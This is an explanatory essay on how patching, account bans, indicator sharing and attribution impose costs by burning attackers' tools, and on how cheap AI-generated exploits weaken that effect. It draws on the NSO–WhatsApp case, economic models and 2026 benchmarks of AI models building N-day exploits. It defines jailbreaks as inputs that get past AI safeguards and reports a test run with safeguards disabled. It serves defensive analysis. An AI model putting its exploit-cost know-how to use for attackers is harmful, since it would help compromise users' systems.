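# Defenses that assume attackers must conserve scarce tools, and how AI weakens them

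## How can detecting an attack cost the attacker more than that one attack?

Computer attackers depend on tools that take money and labor to obtain, such as a way to exploit a software flaw, a stock of accounts, or a rented server. When a defender notices an attack and works out how it happened, the attacker can lose the tool as well as the target. A tool that detection has made useless, or much less useful, is said to be burned. Several standard defenses, including software patching and account bans, get part of their effect from burning tools, and that part depends on the tools being hard to replace.

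A well-documented burn in May 2019 involved NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells governments a phone-spying program called Pegasus. According to WhatsApp's *Complaint* (2019), which opened a lawsuit against NSO, the company sent malicious code to about 1,400 phones between April 29 and May 10. The code traveled inside the settings of WhatsApp calls and could enter a phone even if nobody answered. WhatsApp detected the activity, and on May 13 its parent company, Facebook, announced that it had found the flaw. The two companies closed it and told users to update the app. An NSO employee then complained, "You just closed our biggest remote for cellular," using "remote" to mean a way to install spyware from a distance.

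That employee had lost more than access to 1,400 phones. The same method would have worked against future customers' targets, but now it failed wherever the fix had been applied.

NSO recovered after WhatsApp blocked its methods, according to court documents made public in 2024 and described in The Record's *1,400 Pegasus spyware infections detailed in WhatsApp's lawsuit filings*. NSO began testing a method called Heaven in April 2018 and soon passed it to customers. WhatsApp's security updates in September and December 2018 defeated Heaven. In February 2019, about two months after the December update, NSO had a successor, Eden, which it used for the attacks that spring. After WhatsApp blocked Eden, NSO's customers had a third method, Erised, until some time after May 2020.

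The replacement cost, R, is the money, labor and time an attacker spends to get a working substitute for a burned tool. NSO could evidently bear this cost, though it was hardly trivial. *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* (2025) reports trial testimony that NSO's research and development unit, which looks for flaws and works out how to exploit them, spent $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. Those sums cover all of the unit's work, so they give a sense of scale but not the price of any single exploit.

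### Stopping an attack and burning a tool

Detection can stop the attack in progress, and it can make the tool useless for later attacks. The WhatsApp engineers did both at once, which makes the effects easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other.

In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found that it had been infected with Pegasus, spyware made by NSO. According to Citizen Lab's *FORCEDENTRY* (2021), the spyware had come in through Apple's iMessage by a method in use since at least February. Citizen Lab gave the code to Apple, and in September Fortune (2021) reported that Apple had patched the flaw. Detection came too late to protect the activist, but NSO still lost the tool because of it.

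Two years later Citizen Lab found another NSO method on the phone of someone working for a civil society organization in Washington. Checking that one phone led Apple to update its phones, tablets, computers and watches. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) also advised people at high risk to turn on Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that restricts what the phone will accept, because the researchers believed it blocked this attack. Blocking the attack would not by itself have exposed the method, so if nobody had looked into the failed attempt, the attacker could have used it on the next phone.

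In *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation* (2021), Maddie Stone of Project Zero, a Google team that studies previously unknown flaws, describes each detection of such a flaw in use as "the failure case for attackers", regardless of what happened to the victim.

How much attackers lose when one attack is detected varies. Google (2023), reviewing the previous year's cases, found that different attackers were more often using the same flaws, so a fix prompted by one group's attack was increasingly likely to break another group's tool too. But a fix can also leave attackers able to exploit the same weakness or a similar one. Of the 41 previously unknown flaws that defenders caught attackers using in 2022, 17 were variants of flaws someone had already reported. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, describes a Windows case in which Microsoft's fix was incomplete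 and attackers found another way to reach the same weakness.

### What attackers have to lose

An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. Eden, which installed spyware through a phone call, was an exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. The iMessage flaw was a zero-day until Apple learned of it from Citizen Lab's report. An N-day is a publicly disclosed flaw that attackers can still exploit on systems whose owners have not installed the fix. The iMessage flaw became an N-day in September 2021, after which it worked only against people who had not yet installed the update.

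A jailbreak is the rough equivalent of an exploit for AI models. It is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, such as text that leads a chatbot to answer a weapons question it would otherwise turn down.

Attackers also need accounts and infrastructure. An account is a registered identity on a service, which the service can close. WhatsApp alleged that NSO had opened accounts using phone numbers from Cyprus, Israel, Brazil, Indonesia, Sweden and the Netherlands. Infrastructure means the servers, domains, addresses and relays that an attacker uses. According to WhatsApp's court filings, NSO used an invented identity to lease a server for the 2019 attacks and paid in bitcoin.

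An indicator of compromise is a trace that identifies a known attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents). *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a list that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and industry partners compiled on APT33, a group that security companies consider state-sponsored. The list held nine file fingerprints and email subject lines, five internet addresses and seven domain names, and any organization could search its own network for them.

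Attribution is working out who carried out an attack, and public attribution means announcing it. The security company Mandiant publicly attributed attacks to a Chinese state espionage group it called APT1. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* describes this as the first public outing of such a group. Attribution often starts from something an attacker has reused. For example, one server in the 2019 WhatsApp attacks had an internet address that WhatsApp could link to web domains NSO had used before.

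### What each defense burns

Four defenses destroy these assets in different ways. Patching here includes the changes an AI company makes to its safeguards after learning of a jailbreak.

| Defense | What it burns | Who else benefits | What the attacker must do to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Every exploit or jailbreak that depends on the weakness | Everyone who installs the fix, or everyone who uses the updated service | Find another weakness, or a variant the fix missed, and build a tool for it |
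| Account bans | The account, with any phone number, payment method or good standing attached to it | Other users of the same service, and other services if the provider passes on what it knows | Open, buy or steal a new account that the provider does not connect with the old one |
| Indicator sharing | The listed files, addresses and domains | Every organization that receives the list and acts on it | Alter the files, rent new servers, register new domains |
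| Attribution | Anonymity, and a style of work that investigators did not yet recognize | Other targets of the same group, and governments able to punish it | Change tools and habits, or work through someone else |

Burning matters so much to defenders as a community because, as the column on who else benefits shows, one organization does the work of noticing an attack and the rest get protection for little effort. Paine and colleagues estimate that a single well-shared indicator reaches thousands of organizations. However, only those that act on the news benefit. A patch, for example, burns an exploit only on machines whose owners install it. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) cites a case study in which many users were slow to fix a serious flaw in the Apache web server even after a virus had begun to exploit it.

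The effort needed to recover from detection varies greatly between and within rows. An attacker can change a file's fingerprint by recompiling the program, but changing an internet address may require finding another hosting provider and rewriting code. Defenders rank indicators by how much effort attackers need to replace them.

### Denial, punishment and cost

A defense can discourage an attack by making success unlikely, by making punishment likely, or by making each attempt expensive. Burning works by expense.

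The standard vocabulary separates these less cleanly. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, and adds two looser restraints, economic interdependence and norms. His idea of denial includes defenses that make an attack look futile and defenses that work by "chewing up the attacker's resources and time." He discusses burning an attacker's tools in a footnote under punishment. If the victim of an anonymous attack publishes the attacker's code, so that patches make it worthless, Nye suggests calling the result "imposed disarmament", a penalty that doesn't require knowing who the attacker was. The loss can feel like a punishment, but it is worth distinguishing from fines, sanctions and prison because its size, unlike theirs, depends on the price of a new tool.

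Schechter and Smith's model of theft shows the difference in numbers. They consider a thief who uses one secret exploit to rob organizations one after another. Each theft succeeds with probability s and yields loot L. With probability c the thief is convicted and pays a penalty F. With probability d the theft exposes the exploit and a patch follows. An average theft is therefore worth sL − cF. Since the exploit survives each use with probability 1 − d, the thief can expect to use it 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d times, and the exploit as a whole is worth

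(sL − cF) / d.

In an invented example, each theft with an exploit has an 80 percent chance of yielding $10,000, a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 penalty, and a 5 percent chance of exposing the exploit and ending its use. Each theft is then worth $7,000 on average, and the exploit lasts for an average of 20 thefts, so its total value is $140,000. If better detection doubles the chance of exposure, the total falls to $70,000, even though no single theft has become harder or riskier for the thief.

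In this formula, the thief's income ends when the exploit is burned. A thief who can get another exploit for R pays R after a fraction d of thefts, so burning adds an average of d × R to the cost of each theft. If R is $200,000, burning adds $10,000 per theft, more than the $7,000 the theft is worth, and the thief does better to stop. If R is $1,000, burning adds only $50 per theft, and doubling the chance of exposure adds another $50. The chances of success and conviction are the same in both cases, so denial and punishment work equally well in both, but burning has almost no effect when R is $1,000.

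Burning an exploit can also fail because it comes too late. Schechter and Smith separately consider a thief who automates the attack and hits every target before a patch is ready. Exposure no longer matters to this thief, who is done with the exploit before anyone fixes the flaw. The thief's only remaining risks are being caught and losing the loot.

Fixes can also work without punishment, as the later history of the WhatsApp case shows. In October 2025 a federal judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages from $167 million to about $4 million, as Kovacs (2025) reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt for breaking that order. It cited 23 accounts that it attributed to NSO, according to Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23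 alleged spyware accounts*, but withheld the markers it had used to recognize them. The judge ruled in October that the evidence was not clear and convincing proof. She wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" in limiting the detail, as quoted by Smalley (2026) in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. Punishment had stalled, but the fixes that ended Heaven, Eden and Erised did not depend on any ruling.

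WhatsApp is reticent because defenders' methods can also stop working once they are exposed. An attacker who learns which marker gave an account away can leave it out next time. Nye makes the same point about governments, which may destroy the value of a forensic technique by disclosing it to persuade the public.

Some defenders explicitly aim to raise attackers' costs. Project Zero's motto is "make 0day hard", which Stone's 2022 review explains as making zero-days more costly and resource-intensive to use. Hawkes (2019), in *Project Zero Five Years Of Make 0day Hard*, considered measuring progress by the market price of exploits or by the number detected, but found neither satisfactory. Hawkes preferred to ask whether building an equivalent, equally reliable set of exploits takes longer today than it did a year ago, which is close to asking whether R has risen. The record for 2021 was discouraging.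 Defenders detected and disclosed 58 zero-days in use that year, the most since Project Zero's count began in 2014. Stone judged only two of them novel, so attackers who lost a tool could mostly replace it using techniques that were already public.

These defenses still have some value when R falls. A patch still blocks the old exploit on every patched machine, and a banned account still cannot log in. But the attacker loses less beyond the one attack, and so has less reason to hesitate before using a tool where someone might notice. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) write that defenders have long assumed they have time to patch after a flaw becomes known. They expect AI to turn rare attacking skill into a commodity. If they are right, R will fall for many kinds of tool, though not necessarily at the same rate for exploits, accounts,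 servers and styles of work.

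## When does it pay an attacker to hold a tool back?

An attacker who may lose a tool by using it has a reason to save it for a target that matters. But while the attacker waits, someone else may report the flaw the tool exploits, or a routine update may remove it, leaving the tool useless before the attacker has gained anything from it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) expresses this tradeoff as a formula. It compares the attacker to a spy service that wants to save a double agent's big lie for an important moment, but risks the enemy discovering the agent first.

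### A model of waiting

The model runs in steps of, say, a year. Each year the attacker learns the current stakes, s, meaning how much using the tool now would be worth. The attacker knows how often high and low stakes come up, but not what next year's stakes will be. The best plan is to use the tool whenever s is at least some threshold, T.

Two probabilities describe the tool. Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker leaves it alone. A discount factor, w, reflects the fact that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. G(T) is the average gain in the years when the stakes reach the threshold. The value of the tool, V, is then

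V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

The first part covers years in which the attacker strikes, collects the gain, and keeps the tool with probability S. The second part covers years in which the attacker waits, gains nothing, and keeps the tool with probability P. V appears on both sides because a tool that survives is worth as much next year as it was this year. Solving for it gives

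V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by rolling a die to set each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. Suppose w is 0.9 and S is 0.2, so the attacker has an 80% chance of losing the tool each time they use it. The table shows what the tool is worth under each plan, first if an unused tool is likely to still work the next year (P = 0.9) and then if it is unlikely to (P = 0.3).

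| Lowest roll on which the attacker strikes | Average gain per strike | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.27 | **4.27** |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.66 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.92 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 5.0 | **4.95** | 3.23 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.41 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.39 | 1.34 |

If a tool is likely to stay usable while it is held back, the attacker does best to wait for a roll of 4 or higher, although waiting for a 3 or higher is almost as good. Waiting this way makes the tool about 16 percent more valuable than striking on every roll. If the tool will probably be unusable by next year, the attacker should strike at once, whatever the roll.

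Stealth has the opposite effect on timing. In Axelrod and Iliev's calculations with P at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as S rises from 0.1 to 0.8, because an attacker who expects to keep the tool after using it can use it when the stakes are lower. Burning deters attacks through this effect, as better detection lowers S and leads attackers to wait for higher stakes.

An attacker also has more reason to wait when the stakes vary widely. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker with the durable tool should wait for at least a 5, because the rare big occasions are worth so much more than the ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev think international politics looks like this. Someone who steals credit card numbers, by contrast, faces much the same stakes every day, so they gain nothing by waiting and do best to use the tool as soon and for as long as possible.

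They warn defenders that a quiet period doesn't show that a country's rivals lack tools, since the rivals may be waiting for an occasion that justifies losing a tool by using it.

### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four episodes, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They judge its persistence low because it depended on four zero-days. (If each of four flaws had a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, all four would last only 66 percent of the time.) Its stealth was high, since it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because a delay to Iran's program was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All three factors favor early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

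Soon afterward, an attack that Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. The attackers had made mistakes that suggested haste. The attack's poor stealth should have favored patience, but Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran's leaders badly wanted to show that they would not take Stuxnet passively.

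The third case is the steady espionage that American officials attribute to the Chinese military, and that China denies. Perhaps the spies used their tools instead of saving them for a crisis because they expected the tools to become obsolete. Or perhaps they expected to still be able to use them afterward, since some victims took years to notice anything.

In the last case, which doesn't involve computers, China stopped exporting rare earths in 2010 after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler. Rare earths are needed for electronics and cars, and China supplied 97 percent of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early. The threat was worth saving for a bigger dispute because it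 would have stayed effective for years if unused, but everyone would notice it once China used it.

These cases illustrate the model better than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth, persistence and stakes from the same events they were explaining. They also offer two explanations that would each fit the espionage case. Paulson and Griffin object in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the stakes are too loosely defined to measure, and that every situation looks like high stakes in a polarized political climate. They also point out that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, and that the formula leaves out what an attacker loses when a victim discovers the operation, such as the diplomatic damage to the United States when Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone.

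In their alternative model, the attacker gains as long as the operation stays hidden and suffers losses once it is discovered. If those gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the best choice is to strike immediately or never. If the gains rise and fall at random, the best time to strike varies a great deal. Unless future gains were very uncertain, their model implies that Stuxnet should have been used at once, as Axelrod and Iliev's does, so the Stuxnet case can't show which model is right.

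### How long unused tools used to last

Persistence is the part of the model with the best supporting data. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the American research organization RAND, examined 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016 to find how long the flaw behind each one took to become public knowledge. The exploits came from a private group that the researchers called BUSBY, whose members were active in the gray and white markets for exploits, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

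Some of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers used the method medical statisticians use when some patients outlive a trial. They estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the flaws the group was holding in a typical year, and 0.87 percent in a typical 90 days.

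From these figures, P is roughly 0.87 if we use the average life and assume a constant risk, or about 0.94 if we count only rediscovery. The durable tool in the dice example, with P at 0.9, is therefore a fair model of a good zero-day before AI. A government that held such tools had good reason to wait before using them, and little reason to tell software makers about them.

Ablon acknowledges that the estimate generalizes only to similar collections and that it compares one private stock with public knowledge. A flaw that two rival governments both held in secret would therefore count as undiscovered. Other researchers found much more overlap. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports that people independently rediscovered 12.87 percent of flaws in the Chrome browser within 60 days, and that the rate across the whole dataset reached 19.6 percent in 2016. If 19.6 percent were the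 yearly loss, P would be near 0.8, and the dice-rolling attacker would strike on a 3. The two studies asked somewhat different questions, so neither refutes the other, but their results differ enough to change an attacker's best plan.

Persistence also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that as more effort went into the search, each secret exploit would become less likely to last, and attackers would use it sooner and for lower stakes. They also expected prices to fall, because supply would grow while each exploit lost value. They were writing about the growing market for zero-days, but the argument applies equally to AI systems that search code. A 2026 opinion article in IT Brief argues, without offering measurements, that holding an exploit back becomes riskier when AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

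### When the attacker can get another tool

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the attacker has one tool and never gets another. The following extension, which is not in their paper, assumes that an attacker who loses a tool always pays the replacement cost, R, and has a new one ready by the next year.

Let W be the value of being in business with a working tool. An attacker who strikes gains s now, and next year has a working tool either way, but has to pay R for it with probability 1 − S. An attacker who waits gains nothing now, and next year has to pay R with probability 1 − P. The two choices are worth

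strike: s + w[W − (1 − S)R]

wait: w[W − (1 − P)R].

Subtracting one from the other removes W, and striking turns out to be better whenever

s > w(P − S)R.

P − S is how much using the tool raises the risk of losing it. The right-hand side is therefore the average cost, in today's terms, of replacing tools that would have survived if the attacker had not used them.

The same subtraction in the original model gives s > w(P − S)V, with the tool's value in place of its replacement cost. An attacker guards an irreplaceable tool according to what it could earn, but guards a replaceable one only according to what another would cost.

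Replacing a tool makes sense only if the new one is worth more than R. With w at 0.9, P at 0.9 and S at 0.2, that holds as long as R is below 4.95, which is also the value of the irreplaceable tool. The table shows how the attacker's plan changes as R falls. Its last column repeats the calculation with perfect detection, so every use burns the tool.

| Replacement cost | Lowest roll worth striking on (S = 0.2) | Lowest roll worth striking on (S = 0) |
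|---|---|---|
| Above 4.95: not worth replacing | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When R is 4, the attacker strikes only if the stakes exceed 2.52, so it waits for a roll of at least 3. With perfect detection it would wait for at least a 4, so better detection still makes it hold back somewhat more. When R is 1, the threshold is 0.63, and perfect detection raises it only to 0.81. Every roll exceeds both thresholds, so the attacker strikes on any roll, however good detection is.

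Defenders could easily mistake a rise in the number of tools attackers lose for success. An attacker who strikes only on a 4 or better is active in half of all years and loses a tool through use in 40 percent of all years. An attacker who strikes on every roll loses a tool in 80 percent of years. Defenders would be eliminating twice as many tools because attackers had stopped caring about losing them.

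*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, gives a sense of what R used to be for a government. It estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working at all times would cost about $125 million to $375 million over five years, and as much as $625 million if routine software updates kept breaking the weapons. The estimate assumes that an exploit cost between $0.63 million and $1.88 million, depending on its complexity, which is a rough range based on the bounties that an exploit broker advertised.

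At the upper price, with the same S, P and w as before, the attacker should leave alone any target worth less than about $1.2 million. If a substitute cost $1,000, that threshold would fall to $630, and nearly any target would be worth the risk. How close AI has brought real exploits to such prices is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by type of tool.

Under this rule, a fall in P can also remove restraint, even if R does not change. If P falls to 0.3 while S stays at 0.2, using the tool adds only 10 percentage points to the risk of losing it, and even an expensive tool is hardly worth saving. AI could plausibly weaken restraint in both ways at once, by making substitutes cheaper and by making secret flaws less likely to stay secret.

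### Crime as a business

For a criminal who commits the same kind of theft over and over, the stakes hardly vary and there is no better occasion to wait for. What burning can do is make the whole business unprofitable. A simple formula, again an illustration and not a published result, shows when it does:

profit per use = g(1 − b) − m − dR.

Here g is the gain from a successful use, b is the chance that a defense blocks the attack before the attacker gains anything, m is the running cost of each attempt, and d is the chance that the attempt burns the tool. The last term, dR, is the average cost of burning the tool, which also follows from Schechter and Smith's model of theft.

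Suppose that a successful attempt brings in $10,000, defenses block half of all attempts, each attempt costs $500 to run, and one attempt in ten burns the tool. Before replacing burned tools, the criminal makes an average of $4,500 per attempt. If a replacement costs $100,000, burning adds an average cost of $10,000 per attempt, and the criminal loses $5,500 each time. Someone who already owned a tool might as well use it up or sell it. But a tool lasts ten attempts on average and earns only $45,000, so nobody would pay $100,000 for the next one, and the thefts would stop.

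If a replacement costs $2,000, the same detection rate of one in ten costs the criminal only $200 per use, leaving a profit of $4,300. Even if the criminal had to replace the tool after every use, the profit would still be $2,500. At the one-in-ten rate, defenders would have to block more than 93 percent of attempts, instead of half, to make the business unprofitable.

The cost of tools also changes the relative value of small improvements in each defense. Blocking one more attempt in a hundred costs this criminal $100 per use, whatever tools cost. Burning the tool one more time in a hundred costs $1,000 per use if R is $100,000, but $20 if R is $2,000. By this measure, detection that burns tools is ten times as effective as blocking at the higher R and a fifth as effective at the lower.

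### Attackers who avoid work

There is evidence that the cost of new exploits limited attackers. Earlier research found that attackers on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, although security standards have tended to assume that attackers will eventually exploit any flaw they can, and so advise organizations to fix every severe one. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) explains the difference by the fixed cost of building an exploit. The paper covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary machines, mostly through N-days, and not the specialized groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

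In their model, an attacker pays a large sum up front to develop an exploit and almost nothing to keep it going. Income then declines as people patch their machines. At some point it pays to invest in a new exploit, and the model gives the best time to wait:

wait = (1/δ) ln[C/r − nδ/(λ + δ)].

C is the cost of the new exploit and r is the revenue from each compromised machine, so C/r is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover the cost. n is the number of extra machines the new exploit would open up, λ is the rate at which people patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer when the new exploit is more expensive, and less when it opens up more machines. As C falls, the wait shrinks to nothing. Allodi and colleagues note that the attacker assumed in security standards, who exploits everything, is the special case where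 C/r goes to zero.

Several predictions follow. A mass attacker who can exploit one flaw in a version of a program has no reason to acquire an exploit for another, because both flaws expose the same machines and n is therefore zero. Attackers should prefer flaws that are easy to exploit reliably. They should also switch slowly, with at least 100 days passing before a new exploit is worth more than an old one.

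To test these predictions, Allodi and colleagues used records from the security company Symantec covering more than a million computers, each for up to three years. They matched each recorded attack to the flaw it targeted and looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar machines, which gave them about 2.3 million observations. If attackers were work-averse, the second attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the first, less often a flaw in a different version of the same program, and almost never a different flaw in the same version.

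Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for every type of software. The full predicted order held for browser plug-ins, and office programs saw no attacks on new flaws. Results for servers were mixed, and the two rarer kinds of attack were too close in frequency to rank. Even when two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20 percent of cases. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the working life of an exploit at two years before a new one replaced it.

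Internet Explorer was the exception. Contrary to the prediction, attackers used two different flaws in the same version of the browser. A single pair of flaws caused the anomaly, and the public exploit code for one was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit cost almost nothing to make. This is only one pair, but attackers' use of both exploits is what the model implies when C is close to zero.

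The statistical support is modest. After accounting for differences among users, Allodi and colleagues found that the number of machines attacked varied with delay, complexity and impact in the directions they expected, but their regressions explained only about 10 percent of the variation. They also couldn't observe the attackers, so they can't rule out other explanations. Perhaps only a few people had the skill to write good exploits and they were short of time, or perhaps attackers had trouble finding suppliers for the parts of an attack. Which explanation is right may not matter much for judging the effect of AI. Skilled labor is scarce under both the paper's own explanation and the first alternative, so AI that supplied it would weaken the restraint in either case.

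Some of Allodi and colleagues' advice to defenders assumes that C stays high. If mass attackers use only one flaw per software version, an organization that can't update its software may be nearly as safe with a filter that stops that one exploit. They suggest that filtering could sometimes be better than patching, which can break things by fixing more than necessary. But a filter against one exploit protects much less than an update if the attacker can easily build another exploit for a different flaw in the same version. They collected their data in July 2013, when building that second exploit was rarely worthwhile for an attacker.

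### What the models leave out

All of these attackers weigh gains against the cost of a tool. The gains need not be money: Allodi and colleagues allow for status on hacker forums, and Axelrod and Iliev's stakes can be military or political. But the attacker still has to compare the gain and the loss on one scale and act on the result. Someone who wants to do harm whatever they lose will not stop because dR exceeds the profit, and neither will a government unit that has to spend its budget. For such attackers, burning a tool matters only when money or skill runs out.

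Like Axelrod and Iliev's model, the replacement-cost extension leaves out retaliation and diplomatic damage, a gap Paulson and Griffin found in the original model. The formulas also treat the defender's efforts as fixed, but a real defender can shift money from detection to blocking as R changes.

The models also leave out the time a fix takes to spread. In *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, Hall and Rowe (2018) point out that attackers can use this time to strike other targets, and sometimes the same one again. The yearly probability S is a single number, so it doesn't show how much an attacker can still do with a tool between its detection and the last installation of the fix. An attacker who can do a lot in that time has even less reason to hold the tool back.

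A delay in replacing a lost tool, by contrast, gives the attacker more reason to hold it back. The extension assumed that a new tool would be ready by the next year. Suppose instead that R is 1 but the attacker has to sit out one full year after losing a tool. Losing a tool now costs the attacker a year's profit as well as the price of a new one, for a total of about 2.7 instead of 1, and more than half of that comes from the delay. The attacker should then skip the lowest roll, whereas before every roll was worth using. An AI system that produced exploits cheaply but slowly would leave some of the old restraint in place, while one that produced them quickly would remove it even if the price stayed the same.

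The RAND study suggests that writing the exploit was rarely the slow part. The BUSBY group developed more than 70 percent of its exploits in a month or less, so finding a suitable flaw accounted for much of an attacker's delay. Attackers can avoid the delay by keeping spares. NSO, for example, had Erised available after WhatsApp blocked Eden. Ablon advised people on the offensive side to keep a few flaws for each software package. A spare still costs money to replace once used, but while it lasts, detection doesn't interrupt the attacks.

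## How cheaply can AI produce a new exploit?

Until recently, outsiders had to guess the cost of replacing a burned exploit from brokers' price lists and the budgets of companies such as NSO. In 2026 several groups began to measure the cost more directly. They gave AI models a software flaw, or a program containing one, and recorded what the models built, how long they took and how much the computing cost.

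Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed of these measurements in June. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well models turn a published security fix into an attack. A fix shows which code changed, which gives attackers a good idea of where the flaw was, but specialists used to need a long time to turn that into an exploit. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of the 25 N-days it studied took a month or more to exploit.

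### Patches for Firefox and Windows

The Firefox test covered 18 patches to the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. For each patch, the model received the public code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the program with and without the flaw. The researchers withheld the private bug report and removed the test that Firefox's developers had written to check the fix. The model had a command line and a text editor, but no internet access.

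Xiao and colleagues graded proofs of concept and working exploits separately. A proof of concept is code that triggers a flaw, for instance by causing a crash, without giving an attacker control. It counted only if it crashed the vulnerable version and not the patched one, which ruled out crashes from unrelated bugs. A working exploit had to read a random secret from a file that code in a web page should never reach, and it had to succeed only on the vulnerable version.

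Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 of them took no more than 40 minutes. The model then built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours.

Windows is a harder target because Microsoft does not publish its source code. This test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that could let a user with few rights take full control of a machine. The model received the compiled files from before and after each patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public advisory. Its program had to crash a fresh virtual machine to count as a success, or take it over to count as a full exploit. A second AI model reran the successful attacks to check for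 cheating.

Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash Windows within six hours, for a total of about $2,200, or roughly $120 per flaw. It also built eight full exploits, which give an attacker control, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, about 16 times the cost of a crash.

The gap between models also widened at that step. The publicly available Claude Opus 4.8 came fairly close to Mythos Preview on proofs of concept, with 11 against 14 on Firefox and 15 against 18 on Windows. But it built only two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones, even though Anthropic had turned off its safeguards for the test. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it triggered seven of them every time, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

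Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. If attackers avoid difficult flaws because of the work involved, as Allodi and colleagues found, such ratings are a sensible guide to what to fix first, but they become a worse guide when a model can do that work.

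These results come from one company's tests of its own models, and the targets were simpler than real ones. The Firefox exploits attacked a single component running on its own instead of the full browser, and the Windows exploits required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine.

### Finding a flaw, causing a crash and taking control

The lowest prices quoted are mostly for something less than a working exploit. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, for example, gives the cost of finding a flaw. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, tested seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. The flaw was not in the models' training data. In the earliest test, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

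The tenfold fall in two months is based on a single flaw, and Xint knew beforehand that there was a flaw to find. An attacker without that knowledge also has to pay to search code that turns out to be sound.

Any hint about where to look, even one less detailed than a patch, makes the search cheaper. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about. His AI agents still found it, and he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

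Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) reports prices for a mixture of crashes and exploits. Anyday, which sells security products, gave GLM-5.3 the patches and public advisories for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so anyone can download and run it. It reached "at least a reproducible crash" on more than 200 of the flaws. The median cost was $25.42, and the cheapest success cost $6.36.

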